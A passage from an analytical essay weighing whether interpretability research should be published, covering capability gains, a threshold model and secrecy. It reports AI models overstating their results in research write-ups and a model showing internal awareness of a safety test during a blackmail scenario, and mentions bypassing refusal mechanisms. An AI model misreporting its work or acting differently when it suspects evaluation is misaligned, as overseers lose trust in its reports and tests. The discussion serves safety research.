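- Training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce different features.

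The last failure is the biggest problem for anyone hoping to copy a model's "real" concepts into a better design, because the list of concepts an autoencoder finds depends partly on chance. Autoencoders also lose information. Charbel-Raphaël noted in his review that if an autoencoder reproduces only 65% of the variation in a model's activations, replacing the activations with its output would leave a very poor model. A developer rebuilding a model from its features would therefore start with something much worse than the original.

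Partly because of such problems, some researchers, including Google DeepMind's team, have turned from reverse-engineering to practical goals. Barez and colleagues call this orientation "pragmatic" and associate it with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for safety problems. It is one of six orientations they list. Another, the "ambitious" one, still seeks complete mechanistic understanding, and the rest include studying how models develop during training and using AI to automate interpretability. Potts also urged the field to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement.

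The shift toward practical work probably makes small capability gains more common. A team that judges its methods by whether they fix a measurable problem will produce tools that work, and a commercial developer can use those tools on other problems. But the shift also draws effort away from the complete understanding that Bushnaq thought would be so powerful. If he is right, a large gain has become less likely in the near term, at least from the teams that have made this shift.

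### Do AI research agents shorten the path from finding to product?

Turning a discovery into a better model used to take months or years of skilled work. H3 came nine months after Anthropic's induction-head study, and Qwen's tests came about two years after Bondarenko and colleagues tried a similar gate. AI agents now do much of this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach.

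Agents are much weaker at inventing something new. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

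That last detail matters for publishing because it suggests that agents get further once a person has published the idea. The newer models were presumably also more capable in general, so publication may not explain all of the difference. Still, agents are well suited to much of the work of turning a finding into a product. For example, an agent could use a published description to run a search like Qwen's comparison of gates. Patel and Han report a similar remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could simply test many of the past improvements in training data.

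Agents can't remove the need for compute. Qwen's gate, for example, takes only a few lines of code, but testing it at scale took a lot of compute. If the benefits of the most valuable designs appear only in large models, a company with thousands of agents would still have to choose which few ideas to test at full scale.

The best evidence on how fast research is moving inside a frontier company comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured on a combined benchmark index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included,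 the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not account for the acceleration. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most progress at the frontier, but the models they studied predate the acceleration, so ideas may matter more now. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

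Neither Epoch AI nor METR measured how quickly agents can turn a published interpretability finding into a better model. Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent one particular method. METR measured the overall pace at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and did not separate interpretability's contribution. Turning a finding into a product probably takes less time now, since agents do more of the engineering, but nobody has published a figure.

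### What companies have not published

Frontier companies have good reasons to keep a useful discovery to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell whether any of that information came from interpretability, but Anthropic employs one of the field's largest teams, and Amodei has said the company intends to gain a commercial advantage from its interpretability research.

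Statistical studies can show that private techniques exist, but not what they are. Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute, with the most efficient major developer about 60 times as efficient as the typical small one. Better data, fine-tuning methods, the use of stronger models as teachers, engineering skill and discoveries about a model's internals could all contribute. Even within one company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. A private 1.7-fold gain from interpretability would be too small to notice among differences of that size.

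## Why might private research have to begin before the dangerous findings arrive?

Researchers could go on publishing everything until they make a discovery that looks dangerous, and keep only that one private. Soares thought they would have to change course earlier. The argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* comes down to five steps:

1. The field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities.
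2. It needs to grow, and secrecy would hinder its growth.
3. If it ever understands AI well enough to make a real difference to safety, it will come across serious capability gains on the way.
4. Nobody can take back a published finding.
5. Researchers therefore need to start working privately before those gains appear.

Soares's argument depends on an unstated premise, that publication is permanent. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, point out that even if authors could delete every copy of a paper, someone might remember the method and write the program again. Keeping a finding private unnecessarily is easier to correct, because researchers can still publish it a year later.

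Soares offered this as a guess and left the decision to the people doing the research. The guess that no dangerous insight was close has held up so far, since the measured gains have been modest. The need for openness is also easy to accept, because newcomers get noticed by publishing. But a field that already has many researchers loses less when its growth slows. The claim that capability gains will come first is harder to judge.

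### Would capability gains come first?

One reason to expect this is that many people are looking for such gains. Hobbhahn and Chan write that most people in machine learning either want more capable systems or have careers that reward building them. A widely read interpretability paper therefore reaches more people who want to improve models than people who want to make them safe.

Capability gains are also easier to recognise. An engineer can test a new design on a small model, but a safety researcher has no score that measures how a model would behave in conditions nobody has tried. The engineer can also often manage with partial knowledge. The designers of H3 only had to know that earlier state space models were bad at recall. A safety researcher may need nearly complete knowledge of a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that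 it found no circuit for deception, even though one could be in the other 70%.

The argument also sets a higher bar for safety than for capabilities, because it compares the point at which interpretability "saves us" with a serious improvement in capabilities. A field that makes steady progress will usually clear the lower bar first, so the claim is plausible. But the record so far is hardly a test of it, because the field has cleared neither bar.

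Modest safety uses of interpretability have started to appear, a little later than the modest capability gains. In August 2025 Potts could still cite the extreme flattery of users by OpenAI's GPT-4o as a failure that interpretability had apparently done nothing to fix. People noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find the cause.

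The following year Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit the model before release. One part of the tool translates activations into sentences, and another tries to rebuild the activations from those sentences. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the tool's translation of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected this kind of awareness more than 5% of the time. This is useful because a refusal is weaker evidence of good character if the model suspects a test, but it doesn't show what the model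 would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

### Would the gains matter if they did come first?

Someone could accept that capability gains will come first but doubt that they will do much harm, because developers already find many other ways to improve models by trial and error. Suppose developers find twenty useful improvements a year and safety researchers find two. One more for each group would speed up the developers by 5% and the safety researchers by 50%.

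This reply assumes that the extra improvement is an average one and that the other routes stay open. The second assumption may be wrong. A commenter on Soares's post relayed the argument that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, which may push developers to look for ideas in interpretability instead.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against dismissing even small gains in capabilities. If every safety researcher excuses a small contribution, the contributions add up, which is hard to dispute. The essay also argues that a little extra progress early on has large effects later, because progress is exponential. But on a steady exponential curve, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later level forward by the same amount of time, whether it comes early or late. The effect grows only if better models speed up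 the research that produces the next ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun to happen, so the case against dismissing small gains is stronger now than it would have been a few years ago.

Soares made a more radical objection in an earlier post, *A note about differential technological development*. He argued that research can do harm even if it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at all kinds of thinking, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers have one year to spare. A discovery that completes the 900 parallel years but brings AGI two years closer leaves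 24 years, too few to finish any of the four long pieces.

On this view, publishing interpretability research could be a poor trade. Soares's clearest example of work that many people can share is using good transparency tools to study an artificial mind. The slow work is theoretical, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. If interpretability made AI more capable, the theorists would lose years they need, in return for progress that a larger workforce could have made anyway.

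Commenters on the post questioned the numbers. One asked whether building AGI also has slow steps, in which case a finding that helped only with the quick ones would not bring AGI much closer. Another suggested that researchers might not need a complete theory, because methods good enough for the next generation of models could produce AI systems that help align the generation after that.

The example also depends heavily on the single spare year. Losing two years would make no difference if AGI were 40 years away. If it were 10 years away, the 25-year projects could not be finished in time anyway, and only the shareable work could be. AI also now does a good deal of research itself and may shorten both kinds of work, so the example is more useful as a warning against comparing percentages than as a description of the present.

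### Should capabilities research close first?

Soares considered openly published capabilities research a more urgent problem than interpretability. He wrote that anyone who wants AI researchers to keep their insights private should start with the people trying to make AI more capable. A contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, identified only as Richard, thought researchers should publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work because its risks are far down the list of things to worry about.

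Soares's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since proposed restricting capabilities research by law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times that many to train. Better algorithms would keep making models under this limit more capable, so the coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Efficiency gains would matter more under such a limit, because a tenfold gain, from interpretability or anything else, would let a permitted run achieve what had previously taken ten times the limit.

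Companies have closed much of their research for commercial reasons. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports a study by the metascientist John Ioannidis of all 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more. The study excludes blog posts, technical reports and publicly traded companies such as Google, so it understates how much the industry discloses. One researcher quoted in the article calls Google's 2017 paper on the transformer a cautionary tale, because the whole industry used the design and nobody paid Google for it.

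This kind of secrecy addresses only part of Soares's concern, because a company that keeps a discovery from its rivals can still use it to build a stronger model. Soares wanted a network of researchers from different organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance the capabilities frontier. An interpretability team inside a frontier company would find that promise hard to keep, since it doesn't control what its colleagues do with its results.

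A commenter on Soares's post pointed out another weakness of voluntary secrecy: the people who worry most about AI are the most likely to withhold their work. The fastest progress may then come from teams that like to share and believe that more capable systems will be aligned anyway.

### A model of when to stop publishing by default

A simple calculation shows how these considerations affect timing. Suppose researchers publish by default but review each finding first and hold back any that looks dangerous. Let

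- p be the chance that a finding carries a significant capability gain,
- H be the harm from publishing such a finding,
- B be the benefit of publishing a finding openly instead of sharing it privately, and
- d be the share of dangerous findings that the review catches.

Each finding brings a benefit of about B and an expected harm of p(1 − d)H. Publishing by default pays as long as

B > p(1 − d)H,

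so the limit is p = B / ((1 − d)H).

As an illustration, let B be 1 and H be 200, so that one dangerous publication cancels the benefit of 200 others. If the review catches half of the dangerous findings, the limit is 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1%. At that limit, one finding in 100 is dangerous and one in 200 is both dangerous and missed by the review, which is just enough to cancel the benefit of publishing.

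Suppose p starts at 0.1% and doubles every year as the field's understanding improves. It reaches 1% after log₂(10), or about 3.3, years. If private channels take a year to build, people have to start building them within about 2.3 years, when p is only 0.5% and publishing by default is still the better policy.

| Share of dangerous findings the review catches | Limit on p | Years until p reaches it | Years until work on private channels must start |
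|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 5% | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Mistakes in estimating H and B matter less than mistakes in estimating how fast p doubles. Because p doubles every year, halving H or doubling B postpones the limit by only one year. If p doubled every six months, a field whose review caught half of the dangerous findings would reach the limit in about 1.7 years. If its private channels took two years to build, they would not be ready in time even if work began now.

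The model also suggests that stopping too early is better than stopping too late. Near the limit, the benefit and the harm almost cancel, so stopping slightly early or late makes little difference. Past the limit, the harm keeps doubling while the benefit stays the same. If the harm doubles every year, stopping two years early gives up a net benefit equal to about 0.9 years of the benefits of publishing, while stopping two years late does net harm equal to about 2.3 years of those benefits. The real difference is probably larger, since researchers who stop early can still publish what they withheld.

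In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Lucius Bushnaq said that researchers at different organisations had few ways to talk in confidence, and he feared that they would have to build them later, when time was short. He suggested vetting people and using non-disclosure agreements, or at least making promises of secrecy a normal part of the field. A commenter on Soares's post proposed a list of trusted people and organisations, shared rules for different levels of security and perhaps a forum off the public internet, and wanted someone to start testing these measures at once. None of this requires anyone to stop publishing, because a field can set up private channels and use them only for sharing drafts until it needs them for more.

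A finding's use may become clear only after publication, which is another reason to prepare early. The calculation includes this in d but doesn't show it separately. Someone reviewing Anthropic's induction-head study in early 2022 would have seen no reason to withhold it unless they had anticipated H3.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that every dangerous finding is equally harmful, but Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few to do most of the damage. Suppose that 99 of every 100 dangerous findings do 20 units of harm each and the other one does 18,020, which keeps the average at 200. If a review catches the 99 and misses the worst one, d is 99% and the formula gives a limit of 50%. The true limit is about 0.55%, because the review has prevented only a tenth of the harm. A review that caught only the worst finding would raise the limit to about 5%, about the same as catching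 nine in ten at random.

For the same reason, a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Hobbhahn and Chan warn against drawing conclusions from five minor papers that did no harm. If one finding in ten were dangerous, five in a row would still all be harmless 59% of the time.

The few dangerous findings may also bring the largest benefits. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough in understanding superposition that lets researchers follow far more of a model's computations and also cuts the cost of running transformers to a tenth. A fixed B can't represent this case, because the benefit of publishing would also be enormous.

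Nobody knows p, and uncertainty about it should make researchers more cautious. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that p is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average is 1.08%, already above the 1% limit, even though p is probably only a tenth of that limit. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* gives two reasons to doubt that anyone can estimate a similar ratio of benefit to harm: hard numbers are almost impossible to get, and people's intuitions about their own important ideas are rarely honest. Researchers would therefore need a way to estimate p that doesn't rely on the judgment of whoever made the finding. Without one, the formula still shows which quantities matter, but the dates it gives are unreliable.

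Rivals may make the same dangerous findings anyway. According to *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, the best argument for ignoring research's side effects on capabilities is that someone else will probably do the work within about six months. If so, publishing only brings the harm forward by that much. In the model, if rivals would soon publish half of the dangerous findings themselves, H falls to 100 and the limit rises to 2%, which p reaches a year later. But B also falls if rivals would publish the useful findings too. The argument is weakest for the discoveries that matter most here, because a deep insight from interpretability tools that few others can use is less likely to turn up elsewhere within months than another variation on attention.

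B and H also depend on who can use a finding. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. It cites Swire's argument that publishing software flaws helps defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers can fix the ones they know about. Armies, by contrast, don't publish the locations of their land mines, because they have little to learn from outsiders. Interpretability resembles software in that safety researchers have a great deal to learn from one another. Unlike a software flaw, though, a more efficient way to train AI can't be fixed after someone reveals it.

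Because of that difference, the field's own case for openness only partly answers Soares. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the danger warrants it. But they argue that the dual use of interpretability does not justify restricting the research, since openness lets others check results and discover failures. The harms they discuss in this argument are attacks on a model, such as using a published account of its refusal mechanism to bypass it. Developers can respond to those attacks by adding other safeguards. Soares worries about a gain that makes the next model stronger, and safeguards on the present model would not prevent that.

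### Should anyone do research that is too risky to publish?

In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, the safety researcher Stephen Casper questioned whether private work was the right alternative to publishing. He argued that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, because other people may misuse or copy it even if the researchers try to keep it private. Researchers could choose more clearly beneficial projects instead. If someone has to do risky work, he added, it should be people who would not profit from the results.

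Adding leaks to the model can account for this objection. Suppose private work brings one unit of benefit per finding, compared with not doing it at all, and 5% of its dangerous findings leak. The work is then worthwhile only while p is below 1/(0.05 × 200), or 10%. If p starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, it reaches 10% after 6.6 years. If the field stopped publishing by default after 3.3 years, private research would be worthwhile for only another 3.3. After that, on these numbers, researchers would do better to drop the work or find a more secure way to do it.

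Neel Nanda largely agreed with Casper. He thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, and that most projects likely to cause direct harm were probably not worth doing because other projects offered a clearer benefit to alignment. But he made an exception for superposition. He considered it one of the biggest open problems in the field and thought studying it was well worth the risk of advancing capabilities.

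Casper's advice works if researchers can find a safer project that teaches them nearly as much. He had some reason to think they often can. Many techniques that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, so publishing those techniques is unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model. But if Bushnaq is right that alignment and large capability gains require the same understanding, the benefit of the research grows with p, and avoiding everything too risky to publish would mean giving up the kind of understanding that made interpretability worth pursuing for safety. Soares saw the same problem and admitted that he had no good solution.

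## What would be lost if interpretability research went private?

Soares accepted that secrecy would slow interpretability research, but he did not say which kinds of work would suffer. Shared tools and the correction of mistakes would probably suffer most, because both depend on people a private group would not think to include. Secrecy would also make recruiting harder and give companies a respectable excuse for keeping safety research to themselves.

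### Tools that improve through use

In a comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, forum user 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine one big insight that solves interpretability. A small group could keep such an insight private without much harm. But 1a3orn thought interpretability also produces tools, and tools become good because people use them.

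The example was PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. Thousands of people have improved it by reporting faults, correcting a line of documentation, adding an option or rewriting whole parts. Each change does little, but seven changes that each improve the same quality by 10% would nearly double it. 1a3orn hoped for a standard interpretability package that everyone who uses PyTorch would also use. A private group could write the first version, but it would not have thousands of strangers testing it on models the group had never considered.

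1a3orn expected tools for looking inside models to raise capabilities and was willing to accept that. 1a3orn would rather live in a world where, five years on, capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could fairly easily look inside their models, and did so to improve them, than in a world without the tools or the extra progress.

That is a large loss compared with the gains so far. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, six months of better methods would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3.2. The comparable figure for Qwen's gate was roughly 1.7. If research at the frontier has sped up since 2023, six months of better methods would now save even more compute.

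Commenting on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, James Payor doubted that the tools would leave people understanding more. In his view, researchers come to understand a network a little better, someone uses that knowledge to build a more complicated one, and the gain in understanding is soon lost. Even if every component is easy to understand, a powerful system built from them may not be. Hybrid models partly fit this description, since studying induction heads helped designers build new kinds of layers that researchers then had to investigate afresh. But a widely used tool has a better chance of keeping up with new networks than a private one, because anyone who builds a new kind of network has a reason to adapt the tool to it.

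### How three teams explained one small network

Interpretability findings are easy to get wrong because several explanations can fit the same measurements. The main example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) comes from work on a very small network that combines shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the network receives two and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

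In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, or grid of numbers, multiplies the two matrices and picks the shuffle that best matches the product. They gave four kinds of evidence, including traces of the matrices in the network's weights and of their product in its activations.

Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion, that many neurons track where individual cards go. For example, one neuron may help test whether two shuffles together bring the fifth card to the top. They do if the first shuffle puts the fifth card in the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to the top.

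To compare the places, the neuron adds two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first shuffle puts the fifth card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if the second shuffle brings the card here to the top | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel only when the places match, so a positive output means the fifth card is not on top. The neuron outputs nothing when the sum is negative, so other neurons must cover those cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

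Stander and colleagues could explain two of the first team's four kinds of evidence equally well. They could not find the other two, except in one very simple case.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had correctly described properties of single neurons but had not worked out precisely how the neurons combine to produce an answer. They also set a stricter test, reasoning that anyone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee how often it is right without trying every input. They wrote programs that used an explanation to calculate such a guarantee and ran them on 100 trained networks.

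The card-tracking explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0%, and the team could not get a useful figure from the matrix explanation either. The team's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, which the team says it does not yet understand.

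Wu and colleagues also found that some of the earlier evidence was weaker than it had looked. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways and seen the effects they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not work as Stander and colleagues described, and saw similar effects.

This correction depended on openness. The first two teams put their code online. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence. Three of the four people who reconciled the accounts had no institutional affiliation, and the team did part of the work in a training programme for AI safety researchers, so they might never have gained access to a private network.

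Wrong explanations probably matter more for safety than for capabilities, because someone who relies on one to declare a model honest may not discover the error until the model does harm.

### Why openness does not correct everything

Both of the conflicting studies had passed peer review. Lan and colleagues point out that many useful checks appear only in forum comments, chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers have trouble finding them. In one forum comment, for example, a researcher applied a stricter test to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Researchers also get little credit for repeating other people's experiments. Lan and colleagues propose a shared site for such checks, with guidelines that researchers could revise as they learn. If the field went private, researchers would still have little incentive to check each other's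 work, and fewer people would be able to do it.

AI agents could replace some of the missing people. Tan (2025) reports in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that agents can already run interpretability experiments, and that reviewing and trusting their results is now the harder problem. Tan's own system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalise. A private group could use such a system. But rerunning experiments would not have settled the dispute over the shuffling network, because much of the evidence fitted both explanations and someone had to think of a third.

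Open competition also exposes methods that don't work well. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers gave up hope of finding a single best technique. It reports that one favoured approach had generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. A private team that had spent years on such an approach might take longer to drop it, especially if nobody else could try a simpler method on the same problem.

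### Newcomers and outside researchers

Neel Nanda wants interpretability to be a large field that includes many academics, so he is "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He thinks newcomers worry far too much about advancing capabilities, because a first project without a mentor probably won't produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

Newcomers learn mostly from public work. Lan and colleagues note that interpretability needs fewer resources than many other fields, and that beginners can take a public course and talk to experts on open forums. If researchers stopped publishing, such courses would gradually become outdated, and experienced researchers would have less chance to notice talented people they don't already know.

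Publishing may also draw people away from capabilities research. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued that academics will publish something either way, so it is better to interest them in interpretability. The commenter expected academics to prefer projects that also help capabilities, but still thought this would be progress.

Payor worried more about whom publicity attracts. Payor argued that capabilities researchers give the most prestige to work that helps them, so a field that seeks their approval will drift towards their goals. Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had been harmful, because it inspired designs such as Hyena. Payor thought invitation-only workshops were a safer way to recruit. Nanda replied that the same work could bring in many researchers who would do excellent safety research. The capability gains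 from interpretability since then have been modest, which favours Nanda's view, though nobody has measured how much good safety work those recruits have done.

Outside researchers depend on open models as well as published methods. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that researchers cannot do mechanistic interpretability on a closed model, which returns only text. They sometimes can on a model with downloadable weights, though they may also need its training data or code. Once a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that open release lets researchers with less money build on existing systems.

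If interpretability researchers stopped publishing their methods, companies could still release model weights. Outsiders could still examine those models, but perhaps with worse tools than the companies had. They would then struggle to judge a company's claim that it had looked inside a model and found nothing wrong.

### Safety hoarding

A company may keep safety research private for business reasons. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding". A company might want customers to think it alone can make safe models, or hope to comply with new laws before its rivals can. It might hide a technique that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. It might also prefer not to announce a danger it can't yet fix.

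A company that keeps its interpretability research private can easily present its secrecy as caution. A finding that would help others build stronger models is risky to publish, but it is also valuable to the company that keeps it. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led the company to withhold it.

The direct evidence that AI companies withhold safety research is a handful of conflicting personal accounts, and none of it concerns interpretability in particular. Calvin French-Owen, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company did not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that it did publish most of its research on existential risk, but acknowledged that other employees might face more pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers said their company generally leaves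 its staff free to publish, though not everything is published. A newspaper also reported stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind.

The post's author is confident that companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why. Most of it may go unpublished because researchers lack time or because much engineering work is routine. The author suggests comparing how often companies publish safety papers and other papers, which could show whether they are holding back more safety work than before. The author does not have such a study, and even a clear decline would not show why companies were publishing less.

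The best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry, where workers in a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, cited in the post, regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One called crash data "the new gold". Car buyers care about their own safety, but a commenter on the post doubted that a business would choose an AI supplier because its models were slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, since nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. If the commenter is right, companies have the most reason to keep private the methods that make their products more reliable. Goodfire did publish one such method, which uses probes to reduce false statements.

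### What a trusted network, delay or selective secrecy would save

A private network like the one Soares wanted would keep some benefits of openness, because members could share code, repeat one another's experiments and train people they already knew. But it would have fewer people to catch mistakes. If each qualified reader has a 1% chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one of 300 readers notices it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. With 30 readers it is 26%, and probably less if members share the same assumptions. The network would also lack the thousands of users who improve a public tool. Payor admitted having no good answer for independent researchers and small organisations.

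Companies have their own channel for sharing information, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. But the public description does not appear to cover methods of making models safer, and a commenter asked whether the forum had enough staff and independence to matter. Even if the forum works well, it does little for researchers outside those companies.

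Delaying publication does less harm than permanent secrecy, because outsiders eventually get the methods and can check the results. But delays add up when one study builds on another. The three studies of the shuffling network appeared in February 2023, December 2023 and October 2024. If every team had waited a year to publish, and each later team had needed the previous paper before it could start, the last study would have appeared in October 2027. Until then, people might have relied on one of the earlier, incomplete explanations. Delays also keep outsiders permanently behind the companies, and by the time a paper comes out, the company may have retired the model it describes.

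Withholding only the most dangerous findings would keep most papers public, and so could preserve teaching, recruitment and most shared tools. For example, nobody would have withheld three papers about shuffling five cards. But the withheld findings would be among the most powerful, and they would most need outside checks because a developer might rely on them to decide whether a model was safe. If the central method of 1a3orn's standard package were withheld, the public would have no package to improve.

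Selective secrecy would also let companies hoard research, since each would decide for itself which results were too dangerous to share. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests letting outside auditors read all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then certify that the company was sharing enough, without revealing the rest.

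## How could researchers tell that the threshold is near?

Anyone who wants to withhold only the dangerous findings has to recognise them before publication. Researchers have proposed tests ranging from a question an author can answer in an afternoon to experiments that take weeks of computing, but none is reliable by itself. Quick judgements flag too many findings, many safety scores turn out to measure capability, and small experiments can miss a gain that appears only in large models. Even with a good test, it would be unclear who should apply it, because any one group that has a finding can make it public.

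### Differential publishing

In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed differential publishing, in which researchers choose how widely to share each result. They ask how easily the work could advance alignment compared with how much others could use it to advance capabilities. They distinguish four levels of circulation:

1. A private document goes to a few people whom the researchers trust to keep it confidential. This circle usually leaves out newcomers.
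2. A post on LessWrong or the related Alignment Forum is public, but probably reaches a higher proportion of people who care about alignment than any other public venue.
3. A preprint reaches academics, who rarely count blog posts as research.
4. A paper at a major conference reaches the widest and most mixed audience.

A result that could greatly improve AI capabilities would start as a private document, while one that could improve them only a little would be shared with everyone. Hobbhahn and Chan expect the most risk from basic insights into how networks work, because these can change architectures or training. They consider detection methods, such as probes, less risky, and see very little risk in describing one more circuit.

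These rankings are intuitions, and the ranking of probes already looks less reliable because Goodfire has used probes as rewards in training. A result can also spread further than intended. Neel Nanda's study of how small networks learn circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a few publishing decisions will have most of the impact, so a test could sort hundreds of ordinary papers correctly and still fail on the few that matter most. The hardest cases are findings that improve nothing themselves but give somebody else an idea. The induction-head study was one of these, as researchers behind two architecture papers confirmed to Hobbhahn and Chan that it had been a core motivation. Foreseeing that influence would have required guessing how strangers working on other kinds of network might use the study. One commenter doubted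 that anyone could tell in advance which deep insights would help capabilities more than alignment, and expected the answer to become clear only years after publication.

### Kross's rules of thumb

Nicholas Kross offers more definite rules in a 2023 essay. Kross calls interpretability work dangerous if it makes AI systems more capable without making them better aligned with human goals, and suggests judging a project by what it does.

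| What the project does | Kross's verdict |
|---|---|
| Gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking but no reliable way to change it | Dangerous |
| Makes powerful models easier or more efficient to train | Dangerous |
| Makes a model that people rely on weaker or less general, but safer | Less dangerous |
| Steers a model's behaviour, or supports a method that does | Less dangerous |

The rule against pictures without control covers most of the field, including nearly every study that describes a circuit, so it can't show whether the danger is growing. The rule in favour of steering is too permissive, because Venhoff and colleagues used steering to bring a base model's maths scores close to a reasoning model's, which is a gain in capability. A commenter objected that Kross's definition weighs capabilities against alignment, while the rules reject some projects outright. Kross replied that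 most interpretability work makes powerful models more efficient to train or use.

Kross also described what people would see if the field were harmless, and this may be more useful. New results would be evidence for or against competing theories of how neural networks work. Developers would use interpretability techniques to make their largest models safer, even if this made the models somewhat less capable, and progress in capabilities would not speed up. In 2023 Kross knew of no interpretability discovery that had changed how a mainstream model was developed, and concluded that developers mostly ignored the work or gained little from it.

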